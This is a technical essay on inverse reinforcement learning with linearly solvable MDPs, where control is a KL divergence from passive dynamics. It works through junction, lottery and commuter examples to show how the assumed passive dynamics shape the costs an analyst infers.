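# Passive dynamics and KL control costs as an implicit model of demonstrators

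## Inferring costs from behaviour when control means changing probabilities

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of a demonstrator's behaviour to infer what the demonstrator wants. The demonstrator might be a pedestrian, a driver, a laboratory animal or a computer program. The researcher looks for costs under which the recorded behaviour would have been sensible. Behaviour alone does not determine those costs, so every method adds a model of how a demonstrator makes choices based on costs. One family of methods starts from the passive dynamics, which describe what would happen if the demonstrator did nothing. The demonstrator can make some next states more likely and others less likely than under the passive dynamics, but doing so adds a control cost. This cost is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

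The assumption makes the mathematics easy. The analyst can find the best behaviour by solving linear equations, and can find the costs behind a known pattern of behaviour with little more than a formula. But the assumption is also a claim about the demonstrator, which is easy to miss because it is contained in a quantity the analyst sets before looking at any choices.

### Decision problems, forwards and backwards

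The Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of acting over time under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, such as positions on a street map, and a set of actions the agent can take in each. Every action in every state has an immediate cost and a set of probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to minimise the expected total cost. In the first-exit version, which matters most here, costs add up until the agent reaches a terminal state, such as a destination. Much of the literature uses rewards instead, which are negative costs.

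Taking the cheapest action at each step will not do, since a cheap step can lead somewhere expensive, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with how far ahead one looks. The way round this is the cost-to-go, v(x), which is the lowest expected total cost from state x onward. An agent that has v needs to look only one step ahead. The cost-to-go satisfies the Bellman equation,

v(x) = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + E[v(x')] },

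where u is the action, ℓ(x, u) its immediate cost and x' the next state. For most MDPs the minimum has no formula. A computer has to search over the actions, and because v stands on both sides of the equation, it has to repeat the search until the two sides agree.

Reinforcement learning derives behaviour from costs. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the reverse problem of inferring costs from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, both to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what natural systems optimise. Control engineers call this problem inverse optimal control, which *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (Wang, Zhang and Ringh, 2025) treats as a synonym for inverse reinforcement learning. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, described in *Dynamic Discrete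 Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the routes it recommended were 16–24% better on the developers' measure of quality.

Inferring costs from behaviour is difficult because many costs fit the same behaviour. A cost of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. Wang and colleagues give a less trivial example, in which an agent that always picks the action a = 0 is optimal whether its cost is a² or a⁴. More generally, for any function h of the state, one can add the expected value of h at the next state to each step's cost and subtract the value of h at the current state. (With discounting, the added term is multiplied by the discount factor.)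 Over a trajectory these changes cancel except at the two ends, and what remains there can be absorbed into the terminal costs. The optimal behaviour stays the same, though the costs can look completely different. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that for a standard class of models this is essentially the only ambiguity, provided the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

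Rawat and Rust stress that cost tables which predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. This ambiguity is a problem for someone who wants to predict what the demonstrator would do elsewhere, but not for someone who only wants to copy the demonstrator.

A further problem is that real behaviour varies. In an ordinary MDP one action is almost always strictly best, so an optimal walker would take the same turning every day. Economists who estimate such models usually suppose that the person is responding to something the analyst cannot see, such as a passing mood or a parcel to collect, and that the choice only looks random from outside. Much work in machine learning gets the same formulas by giving the agent a direct preference for spreading its choices out. The KL approach is closer to the second explanation, because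 it makes varied choices optimal when the control cost of making one outcome certain outweighs the benefit.

### Picking probabilities instead of actions

In an ordinary MDP the agent picks an action, say "go left", and the action brings a set of next-state probabilities with it. Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, cut out the intermediate step and let the agent pick the probabilities. The result is the linearly solvable MDP, or LMDP. It starts from passive dynamics p(x'|x), the probability of moving from x to x' when the agent exerts no control. The agent replaces these with controlled dynamics π(x'|x) of its own choosing, and at each state it pays

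ℓ(x, π) = q(x) + KL(π‖p).

The first term, the state cost q(x), expresses how undesirable it is to be in x. It can be any function of the state, and it is what the inverse problem sets out to find. The second term is the control cost,

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(x'|x) ln [ π(x'|x) / p(x'|x) ],

with the sum running over next states x'. Each ratio compares how likely the agent makes a next state with how likely that state was anyway, and the sum averages the logarithms of the ratios over what the agent really does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when π and p agree and positive whenever they differ. It is not symmetric: swapping π and p generally gives another number. And it is infinite if π puts any probability on a next state that p rules out, so Todorov requires π(x'|x) = 0 wherever p(x'|x) = 0. The next states that p does allow form its support, and the agent cannot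 leave it. Without this rule nothing would stop the agent from jumping straight to its goal.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the sizes of these costs with a coin toss. The passive coin is fair, heads has a cost of 1, and tails has a cost of 0. If the agent leaves the coin alone, its expected cost is 0.5. Forcing tails avoids the cost of heads but incurs a control cost of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is worse than not interfering. The agent minimizes its expected total cost, at 0.38, by lowering the probability of heads to 0.27.

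The 2006 paper also interprets the control cost as a payment. Before each move, the agent sets a price of ln[π(x'|x)/p(x'|x)] for every possible next state x'. After the move, it pays the price of the state it reached, or receives money if that price is negative. The KL divergence is the average payment.

What makes the LMDP special is that the minimum in its Bellman equation does have a formula. Written out, the equation is

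v(x) = min over π of { q(x) + Σ π(x'|x) ln [π(x'|x)/p(x'|x)] + Σ π(x'|x) v(x') }.

Both sums are averages over π, so they merge into one. To merge them, define the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), a positive number that is large where the cost-to-go is small. Then v(x') = −ln z(x'), and the two sums become

Σ π(x'|x) ln [ π(x'|x) / (p(x'|x) z(x')) ].

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the product p·z. The obstacle is that p·z does not add up to 1 over the next states. Its sum is

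G[z](x) = Σ p(x'|x) z(x'),

the expected desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. The supplementary notes to the 2009 paper, also by Todorov, remove the obstacle by multiplying and dividing by G[z](x) inside the logarithm. The Bellman equation turns into

v(x) = min over π of { q(x) − ln G[z](x) + KL( π ‖ p·z/G[z] ) }.

Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its lowest value, zero, exactly when its two arguments coincide. The optimal controlled dynamics are therefore

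π(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / G[z](x).

The agent multiplies each of the passive probabilities p by z(x'), the desirability of the state x' it leads to, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Since z(x') is the same whichever state the agent comes from, only p captures which moves are easy from each state.

Putting the optimum back in leaves v(x) = q(x) − ln G[z](x), or, after taking exponentials of both sides,

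z(x) = exp(−q(x)) G[z](x)

for every non-terminal state. At a terminal state the cost-to-go is the cost of ending there, so z(x) = exp(−q(x)). Since G[z] is a weighted sum of desirabilities, the whole system is linear in z. With N for the non-terminal states and T for the terminal ones, and P for the matrix of passive probabilities, the first-exit problem reads

(diag(exp(q_N)) − P_NN) z_N = P_NT exp(−q_T),

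which any linear solver can handle in one go. There is no search over actions and no repetition.

*Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Todorov, 2014) shows that repeatedly substituting the linear equation into itself until every path ends gives z(x) as the average of exp(−total state cost) over paths that start at x and follow the passive dynamics to the end. A state is therefore desirable when uncontrolled paths from it often have a low total cost, even for an agent that will exert control. Changing p thus changes the value of every state from which the agent can reach the altered transitions, as well as the local control cost.

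The framework is still in use, usually with "default policy" in place of "passive dynamics". Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to build a method for reusing what an agent has learned, and *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same definition. Esterhuysen and Jonsson multiply the KL term by a temperature λ, which sets how heavily departures from the default are penalised. Todorov fixes λ = 1, so state costs are measured in nats, the same unit as control costs. A cost of 1.39 recovered from someone's behaviour is therefore 1.39 times that person's λ, and converting it to money or time requires further information.

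### From behaviour back to costs

Suppose now that the analyst has p and has watched the demonstrator long enough to know π. Taking logarithms of the optimal dynamics gives

ln [ π(x'|x) / p(x'|x) ] = −v(x') − ln G[z](x).

The last term is the same for every next state x'. Compare two next states, y and y', that are both reachable from x, and it drops out:

v(y) − v(y') = ln [π(y'|x)/p(y'|x)] − ln [π(y|x)/p(y|x)].

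The next state whose probability the demonstrator raised by the largest factor, relative to the passive dynamics p, has the lowest cost-to-go. This may not be the state the demonstrator moves to most often, since that state might also be likely under p.

Each starting state ties together the costs-to-go of the states it leads to. If those groups overlap, as they do on a connected street map where a walker may also stand still, the ties join up and v is determined everywhere except for one constant, which one could add to all states at once. The step from v to q is then the linear equation turned round:

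q(x) = v(x) + ln G[z](x).

Adding a constant c to every v lowers ln G[z](x) by c, so the costs of non-terminal states do not change, while the costs of terminal states all shift by c. Setting one terminal cost to zero fixes the constant.

The exception is a state that no transition leads into. Its cost-to-go can't be compared with any other state's, so its own cost can't be determined. Limited data leaves the costs of more states undetermined. Todorov tested the inverse method on a simulated car that had to park on a hillside. He drew 20 moves from every cell of a 101-by-101 grid of positions and speeds, and could infer nothing about the cells where none of those moves landed.

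Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, make much of this uniqueness. In general MDPs, they observe, a continuum of cost functions fits any given behaviour, and in the LMDP that ill-posedness is gone, which to their mind makes their algorithms far more useful to cognitive science and neuroscience. The claim is right, with the exception just noted, but it helps to see where the uniqueness comes from. A table with a separate reward for each state and action has |S||A| entries, for |S| states and |A| actions. The choice probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) numbers, which is |S| too few. An LMDP has just one unknown cost per state. The function h from earlier no longer has anywhere to hide either. Adding the expected value of h at the next state makes the total cost depend on π in a new way, and the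 LMDP has no slot for such a term, since everything that depends on π must be the KL divergence from p. (The slot reopens if h takes the same value at every state reachable from x, which is how the cost of a state that nobody enters escapes.)

The analyst gets a unique answer by fixing in advance the entire part of the cost that depends on what the demonstrator does. Rawat and Rust discuss a similar approach in economics, where the analyst assumes that the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is known, which also yields a unique answer. They call this assumption "far from innocuous" because, if it is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly but the estimated rewards are wrong. Choosing the passive dynamics p carries the same risk.

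In practice nobody has π exactly, only a list of recorded moves from x to x'. Dvijotham and Todorov fit v to such a list by maximum likelihood, that is, they look for the v that makes the recorded moves most probable. The quantity to minimise is

L(v) = Σ a(x') v(x') + Σ b(x) ln Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x')),

where a(x') counts the recorded moves that ended in x' and b(x) those that began in x. This function is convex in v, so a minimiser that goes steadily downhill cannot get stuck in a false valley. Setting its slope to zero shows what the fit does: it adjusts v until the number of arrivals the model predicts at each state equals the number in the data. Only the counts matter, and which departure went with which arrival makes no difference to the answer. Once v is in hand, z, π and q follow from the formulas above.

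Dvijotham and Todorov call the procedure OptV. Most earlier methods started with a guess at the costs, solved the whole decision problem for that guess, compared the result with the data, then revised the guess and repeated the process. OptV never solves the decision problem, and in their tests on a grid world and a simulated pendulum it ran much faster than the methods they compared it with. They also show that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method, is the special case in which p is uniform. Other convex methods that avoid the repeated solving have followed, such as the one in *On a Probabilistic Approach for Inverse Data-Driven Optimal Control* (2023).

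L(v) depends on the passive dynamics p, which OptV takes as an input, just as it takes the list of states. After introducing the data, the 2010 paper adds: "We are also given the passive dynamics p." The full likelihood has one more term, the sum of ln p(x'|x) over the recorded moves, which Dvijotham and Todorov drop because it does not depend on z. They remark that future work might use this term to learn p under some regularising assumptions.

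### A walker at a junction

As a simple example, a walker stands at a junction where one path leads to a park and the other to a shop. The walk ends at either destination, and the junction has no cost of its own. Under the passive dynamics, the walker would end up at the park with probability 0.8 and at the shop with probability 0.2. Over many days, an observer finds that the walker goes to each half the time.

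Even-handed choices might suggest indifference. Under the model they imply a preference, because the walker has pushed the shop up from 0.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.5, and the park down from 0.8 to 0.5, a factor of 0.625. The difference in cost between the two is

v(park) − v(shop) = ln(0.5/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.92 + 0.47 = ln 4 = 1.39.

The shop's cost is 1.39 nats lower than the park's. Behaviour determines only this difference, so we can set the shop's cost to 0 and the park's to 1.39. The desirabilities are then z(shop) = 1 and z(park) = exp(−1.39) = 0.25. Their expected value under the passive dynamics is G[z] = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, and since q is zero at the junction, the cost-to-go there is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. As a check, the optimal probability of the shop is 0.2 × 1/0.4 = 0.5, which is what the observer saw.

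The walker's total expected cost is also 0.92. The control cost is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. Half the walks end at the park, which adds an expected 0.69. The table compares this total with other things the walker could have done under the same costs and passive dynamics.

| Probability of going to the shop | Control cost | Expected cost of the destination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
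| 0.2 (no control) | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 (observed) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 0.14 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |

Entries are in nats, and some last digits are slightly off because of rounding. Always going to the shop has the highest cost in the table, even though the shop is the better place to be. In the model, this is why a person who definitely prefers the shop would still visit the park every other day.

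Maximum likelihood gives the same result. If the observer recorded 100 walks, 50 to each place, the function to minimise is 50 v(park) + 50 v(shop) + 100 ln[0.8 exp(−v(park)) + 0.2 exp(−v(shop))], which reaches its minimum wherever v(park) exceeds v(shop) by ln 4. More walks would tighten the estimate of the 0.5 probability of each choice, but would not test the assumption that the junction itself has zero cost. If the junction had a cost of 1, for a tedious wait at the crossing, its cost-to-go would be 1.92, but the choices would be the same because no recorded move leads into the junction.

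The example assumed the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. They could describe a path that slopes towards the park, a habit, or the flow of a crowd, and the arithmetic would be the same. An engineer can work out p for a pendulum from gravity and friction, but for a walker somebody has to decide what "no control" means. This raises three questions. Where do the passive dynamics come from, and can the demonstrator's own behaviour help to find them? What does a given choice of p, together with the KL penalty for departing from it, imply about the person? And if p is wrong, how far off are the inferred costs?

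## Choosing the next state: what the demonstrator is assumed able to do

The walker at the junction could set the probability of reaching the shop to anything from 0 to 1, and incurred a control cost only for moving it away from 0.2. This is a reasonable assumption for someone choosing between two paths, but the LMDP applies it to every transition, including those that depend on luck, where it can badly mislead an analyst about what a person wants.

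### Buying outcomes

Todorov's agent picks next-state probabilities directly. As Bušić and Meyn (2018) explain in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, this requires that for any state and any distribution over next states, some action produces exactly that distribution. Garrabé and Russo (2022), in *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, describe the same premise in terms of a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and a system, which gives the probability of each next state after that action. Transition probabilities normally come from combining the two, but the LMDP agent specifies the combined result directly. Garrabé and Russo add that an engineer might need a separate low-level controller to make the state move that way.

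The agent can reach only next states that have positive probability under the passive dynamics p, but it can make any one of them certain at a finite control cost. Making state y certain means setting π(y|x) = 1, which gives a KL divergence of −ln p(y|x). This is 3.0 nats for a state with a passive probability of one in twenty and 16.1 nats for one in ten million, so the cost rises slowly as the state becomes less likely under p. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that a control cost is needed because an agent with a free choice of probabilities would put all of them on the lowest-cost state.

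The premise holds when each action always leads to the same next state and every next state in the support can be reached by some action. Choosing "left" with probability 0.3 is then the same as giving the left-hand state a probability of 0.3. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) says that LMDPs in a sense replace deterministic policies over stochastic actions with stochastic policies over deterministic actions. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) allows π to be read this way or literally, as how the agent itself moves. Writing text one word at a time fits the premise well, since the writer's choice of word determines the next state.

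*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) uses KL control to solve a block-stacking puzzle. Four blocks stand in a tower at one of four places around a ring, and the agent has eight steps to rebuild the tower on the opposite side. At each step it can shift one block to a neighbouring place. Under the passive dynamics, the agent picks the place and the direction at random. A block always lands where the agent puts it, so the only randomness is in the agent's choice of move. The optimal solution moves the first block left or right with equal probability, because the two directions work equally well.

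Esterhuysen and Jonsson state the premise as an explicit condition: if each passive probability is multiplied by any positive weight that depends on the next state, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1, some policy over the real actions must produce the resulting probabilities. They note that deterministic problems meet this condition. Because the weights can be any positive numbers, the condition covers every distribution with the same support as p, even though it looks milder than the requirement in Bušić and Meyn. Esterhuysen and Jonsson's learning algorithm relies heavily on the condition because it draws the next state directly from its estimate of the optimal dynamics, without ever working out an action.

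To show where this assumption fails, Bušić and Meyn add wind and rain to Todorov's example of a car that has to park on a hill. If the weather is part of the state, the LMDP solution makes wind more likely whenever it would help the driver, which would mean that "our control action would modify the weather". Todorov had conceded the point in 2009, writing that the framework cannot model disturbances "outside the actuation space", meaning in directions where the controls have no effect.

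### A lottery ticket

A ticket wins with probability 0.1, and a person can either buy it or walk away. Someone who chose between the two with equal probability would win with probability 0.05, lose with probability 0.45 and walk away with probability 0.5. We take these probabilities as the passive dynamics. An observer watches someone who always buys and therefore wins with probability 0.1 and loses with probability 0.9.

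Both probabilities are exactly twice their passive values. The formula for comparing next states gives

v(win) − v(lose) = ln(0.9/0.45) − ln(0.1/0.05) = ln 2 − ln 2 = 0.

An analyst who uses the LMDP has to conclude that this keen gambler does not care about winning, and that walking away is infinitely worse than winning or losing, since nothing less would make an LMDP agent completely avoid a state that p allows. If the person instead buys nine times out of ten, the factors are 1.8 for winning, 1.8 for losing and 0.2 for walking away, so walking away is only ln 9 = 2.20 nats worse than either. Winning and losing still tie, whatever the rate of buying or the size of the prize, because no buyer can change the ratio of one win to nine losses. An LMDP agent who preferred winning would have changed that ratio, at some KL cost, so the analyst mistakes the gambler's inability to change it for indifference.

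Modeling the purchase and the draw as separate steps does not fix the problem. In the state "holding a ticket", the passive probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, and the person's own results occur at the same rates, so the analyst again infers equal costs. This happens because the LMDP treats the draw as something the person could have influenced and chose not to.

The same error appears when predicting behaviour from costs. Let winning cost 0, walking away 2 and losing 3. The desirabilities are then 1, 0.135 and 0.050. Multiplying them by the passive probabilities and rescaling gives an LMDP agent that wins with probability 0.36, walks away with probability 0.48 and loses with probability 0.16, so 69% of the tickets it buys win.

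### Giving chance its own place

To repair the model, keep the two ingredients of a transition apart. Let P(x'|x, a) be the probability of reaching x' after action a, which nobody can alter, and let μ(a|x) be the default policy, here a coin toss between buying and walking away. The person chooses only the probabilities of the actions, and pays a KL cost for departing from μ. The best policy then takes action a with probability proportional to

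μ(a|x) exp( −Σ P(x'|x, a) v(x') ).

The person averages over chance outcomes before taking the exponential. The LMDP takes the exponential first, which gives each action an effective cost of −ln Σ P(x'|x, a) exp(−v(x')). For the ticket, the average cost is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, but the LMDP cost is −ln(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.050) = 1.93, low enough to beat walking away at 2. The LMDP cost never exceeds the average, and it tends to fall further below the average as the outcomes vary more. An LMDP agent therefore overrates gambles, because it is assumed able to influence their outcomes.

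| | Win | Lose | Walk away | Share of tickets that win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 10% |
| LMDP | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 69% |
| Choice separate from chance | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 10% |

Bušić and Meyn derive this policy for problems in which the agent controls one part of the state and nature determines the other. In the lottery, the agent controls whether it holds a ticket, and nature determines the draw. Their example is a drone that must cross a 15-by-15 grid to a target in the far corner while the wind shifts among five patterns. Far from the target, the drone seems to make less effort under the optimal policy, and they suggest that it is waiting for a wind that will carry it there. In an LMDP, the drone would instead have changed the wind. Bušić and Meyn's more realistic model is harder to solve because the Bellman equation is no longer linear. They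 start from a problem with no state costs, where the passive behaviour is optimal, and follow the solution as they gradually raise the weight on those costs. This took less than an hour on a laptop for the drone problem, which has 1,125 states.

Brian Ziebart made a similar correction to inverse reinforcement learning in 2010, when he introduced maximum causal entropy. His 2008 maximum entropy method makes whole trajectories as varied as possible while matching the data, whether the variety comes from the agent's choices or from chance. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the entropy of a trajectory into two parts, one for the environment's transitions and one for the agent's actions given what it knows at the time. Only the second part is causal entropy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the first part "bonus entropy",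 and it draws an agent towards places where a lot happens at random. The lottery draw has an entropy of 0.33 nats. If that counted as a benefit, someone with no preference between buying and walking away would buy 58% of the time, instead of the 50% predicted under causal entropy.

When transitions are deterministic, there is no effect of chance to remove, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 and 2010 methods then coincide. The 2008 method is an LMDP with uniform passive dynamics so, as before, assuming that the demonstrator can choose the next state directly does no harm as long as actions reliably have their intended effects.

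What would an analyst learn about the gambler from the corrected model? If the person buys with probability β, the model gives

ln[β/(1 − β)] = v(away) − [0.1 v(win) + 0.9 v(lose)].

That equation constrains only the average cost of winning and losing. Finding the gap between them takes a second ticket. Say the person buys the first ticket half the time, and buys another with the same prize but even odds 80% of the time. The first observation makes walking away as costly as 0.1 v(win) + 0.9 v(lose). The second makes it ln 4 = 1.39 nats costlier than 0.5 v(win) + 0.5 v(lose). Combining the two equations gives 0.4 [v(lose) − v(win)] = 1.39, so losing is 3.47 nats worse than winning. An LMDP analyst with the same records would get winning and losing equal both times, but would find walking away equal to them in the first case and 1.39 nats worse in the second. No single set of costs fits both,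 so the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong, which wouldn't be possible with only one kind of ticket.

*On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems* (Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues, 2023) builds a general inverse method on the corrected policy. It expands on *On a Probabilistic Approach for Inverse Data-Driven Optimal Control*, and both papers explicitly aim to avoid the assumption in LMDP methods that an agent can specify its own state transitions. They also let the reference system differ from the real one, and then add a penalty for how far each action's real effects differ from its effects in the reference system. Fitting remains a convex problem because the average of v over random outcomes is linear in v, so giving up direct control complicates the inverse problem much less than the forward one. But OptV needs only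 p and a list of state transitions, whereas this method also needs a model of what each action does and a record of the actions, which a film of a walking animal, for example, would not provide because it doesn't show the commands sent to the muscles.

Garrabe and colleagues tested their method on about 300 recorded steps of a simulated pendulum. It recovered the cost in 40 seconds on average, and the KL divergence between the true and recovered costs, after normalising both, was 0.0016. A causal entropy method took 25 minutes and reached 0.0047, and a version of the 2008 maximum entropy method took 28 minutes and reached 0.124. This ranking is what one would expect if separating choice from chance matters. But the pendulum's controller looked only one step ahead and followed the policy formula that the new method assumes, and the comparison did not include OptV. Garrabe and colleagues also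 recovered navigation costs from real wheeled robots, and robots steering by those costs reached the target from new starting points.

### Fitting an ordinary MDP into the framework

Dvijotham and Todorov anticipate the objection that algorithms based on LMDPs do not solve the problem one wants to solve. They first reply that the formulation is newer than the ordinary MDP but no less natural, since people often use MDPs to model a physical world in which actions are continuous and things also move by themselves. This is a good answer for a pendulum, where random pushes and the motor act in the same direction, but it doesn't address the lottery example.

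Their second reply is that an analyst can embed an ordinary MDP in an LMDP. The idea is to choose passive dynamics and state costs so that an LMDP agent who copies an ordinary action pays exactly what that action costs. If ℓ(x, a) is the cost of action a in state x, this requires

q(x) + Σ P(x'|x, a) ln [ P(x'|x, a) / p(x'|x) ] = ℓ(x, a)

for every action a. The analyst knows P and ℓ, and looks for q and p. The equations are linear in q(x) and ln p(x'|x), and Todorov solves them by combining the two unknowns into c(x') = q(x) − ln p(x'|x), which gives

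Σ P(x'|x, a) c(x') = ℓ(x, a) − Σ P(x'|x, a) ln P(x'|x, a).

Once c is known, p(x'|x) is exp(−c(x')) divided by the sum of exp(−c(y)) over all next states y, and q(x) is minus the logarithm of that sum.

In the inverse problem the analyst does not know ℓ, so Dvijotham and Todorov assume that ℓ is the sum of an unknown state cost and a known action cost. The analyst can then solve the equations for p, and for the difference between the ordinary state cost and q, before observing the demonstrator's behaviour. To do this, the analyst must already know what every action costs the demonstrator.

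When moves are deterministic, each equation has a single term on the left, c equals the action cost, and p is proportional to exp(−action cost). For example, three actions with costs of 0, 1 and 2 give passive probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with q = −0.41. Making the third next state certain then has a cost of −0.41 − ln 0.09 = 2, which matches the original action cost. These passive dynamics are the action costs in another form, with lower-cost moves given higher probabilities, and don't describe what happens when the agent does nothing.

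The match is exact when the agent makes one of the three moves with certainty, but not when it mixes them. An LMDP agent that leaves p alone has a cost of −0.41. An ordinary agent that picks the three actions with the same probabilities has an average cost of 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 = 0.42. The difference of 0.83 nats is the entropy of p, which the LMDP in effect subtracts from the agent's cost for being unpredictable. Dvijotham and Todorov compare the embedding to the relaxation of integer programming, which allows fractional answers to a whole-number problem because they are much easier to find. They say the result is often very similar, but don't promise that it is identical.

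Sometimes the equations have no solution. Suppose an agent can go left, go right or toss a fair coin to decide, each at zero cost. The first two actions require p to assign probability one half to each direction and q to equal −ln 2. Copying the coin toss then costs −0.69 in the LMDP instead of zero. Todorov considers such failures unlikely in practice, because they essentially require more actions than possible next states.

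The lottery has the opposite problem, with two actions and three next states. If both actions are free, the passive probabilities of 0.05 for winning, 0.45 for losing and 0.5 for walking away solve the equations, but so do 0.30, 0.30 and 0.41 (rounded). Under the second set, a gambler who always buys has lowered the probability of winning from 0.30 to 0.1 and raised that of losing from 0.30 to 0.9, so the analyst infers that the gambler prefers losing by ln 9 = 2.20 nats. Both embeddings match the cost of every action exactly. Todorov suggests using this freedom to improve the approximation, and Dvijotham and Todorov rule it out by assuming as many actions as next states. Neither approach lets the analyst learn how the gambler feels about winning.

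### The grid worlds and the pendulum of 2010

Dvijotham and Todorov supported their reply with experiments. They generated behaviour from an ordinary MDP, a grid world with obstacles, and gave it to OptV as if it came from an LMDP. The agent could move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, with one action for each neighbour. An action succeeded with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent landed on one of the other neighbours, all equally likely. Costs depended only on the cell, so the embedding gave passive dynamics uniform over the neighbours. The algorithms received the exact frequencies with which an optimal agent visits each cell, rather than a finite sample.

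The policy that OptV inferred cost 6% more than the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% more on a grid of size 40. Two older methods recovered the policy exactly, as their theory guarantees, but not the costs. OptV's cost-to-go was very similar to the true one, while Ng and Russell's heuristic from 2000 gave quite a different result.

The second experiment used a problem that fits the LMDP, in which a controller had to bring an inverted pendulum close to upright at low speed. OptV recovered the optimal policy with a relative error below 10⁻⁹. Its average cost was 13.06, against 41.15 and 57.21 for the two older methods, although these had to work with a coarse set of actions. Near-perfect recovery follows from the algebra when the demonstrator is an LMDP agent, p is correct and the transition probabilities are exact, so the result mainly confirms that the algorithm works as intended. OptV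 did quite poorly when it estimated a separate value for every state from 12,000 recorded moves in a related pendulum task.

The grid worlds are the more relevant test because the premise was false there, though only slightly. In a cell with eight open neighbours, an agent that mixes its actions can give any one neighbour a probability anywhere between 0.014 and 0.9. That is close to the full range of 0 to 1 that the LMDP assumes, whereas the lottery player can vary the probability of winning only between 0 and 0.1. A failed move also mattered little, because it put the agent in a cell next to the one it wanted. With a discount factor of 0.5, a cost four moves ahead counted for a sixteenth of its size, so bad luck had little time to accumulate.

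The score was also easy to do well on, because it measured how well the inferred policy performed, which depends mostly on ranking the neighbours correctly. The sizes of the inferred differences can still be wrong. An optimal agent reaches its preferred neighbour with probability 0.9 and each of the seven others with probability 0.014, so a comparison within that one cell makes the preferred neighbour better by ln 63 = 4.14 nats, whether the agent's real preference was strong or weak. If moves succeeded 99% of the time, the figure would rise to 6.54 even if the agent's preferences stayed the same. OptV reduces this effect by fitting all the cells together, since neighbourhoods overlap, but the reliability of the moves still affects the inferred costs.

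*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later used a harder grid test for methods that learn from demonstrations which cells an agent must avoid. The agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring cell regardless of the action it chose, and the experiment gradually raised the probability of this. When the probability was low, methods based on ordinary entropy did about as well as the one based on causal entropy. As it rose, the ordinary-entropy methods failed, while the causal method lost only a little reward and broke the constraints only slightly more often.

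## What counts as passive: physics, random choice, habit or indifference

Even when a demonstrator can steer freely between next states, the analyst has to decide what would happen without steering. Todorov expects the passive dynamics p to be a diffusion in most problems with continuous states and a random walk in most with discrete ones. A diffusion describes how small random forces move a physical object, whereas a random walk on a street map is only a rule for choosing turns, which no pedestrian follows when left alone. Other candidates for p are a person's habits, the behaviour of someone who doesn't care where they end up, and the average behaviour of other people. The formulas work with any of these, but the choice changes what the inferred costs measure.

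### One commuter, five baselines

A commuter cycles to work. At a fork near her home, one branch runs level to the main road and the other drops to a river path. She takes the main road on 60% of mornings. The formula for comparing next states gives

v(river) − v(main) = ln[0.6/p(main)] − ln[0.4/p(river)],

which is positive if she prefers the main road. The passive probabilities in the table are invented, but plausible for each meaning of "passive".

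| Passive dynamics | p(main) | v(river) − v(main) | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics: the bicycle rolls | 0.05 | 3.35 | Her reason for steering away from the slope |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.41 | Her overall leaning, whatever its cause |
| Habit | 0.8 | −0.98 | What she wants beyond her routine |
| Indifference | 0.3 | 1.25 | How much the places matter to her |
| Population average | 0.6 | 0 | How she differs from other cyclists |

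The physical meaning of "passive" suits problems like Todorov's point mass, whose state is a position and a velocity. Without control, the mass keeps moving while random forces push it, and control is another force of the same kind. For the commuter, 0.05 is the chance that a riderless bicycle wobbles onto the level branch. Always taking the main road then has a control cost of 3.0 nats each morning, so the analyst has to credit the main road with a large benefit. But turning the handlebars takes almost no effort, so most of the 3.35 nats comes from treating ordinary steering as hard work.

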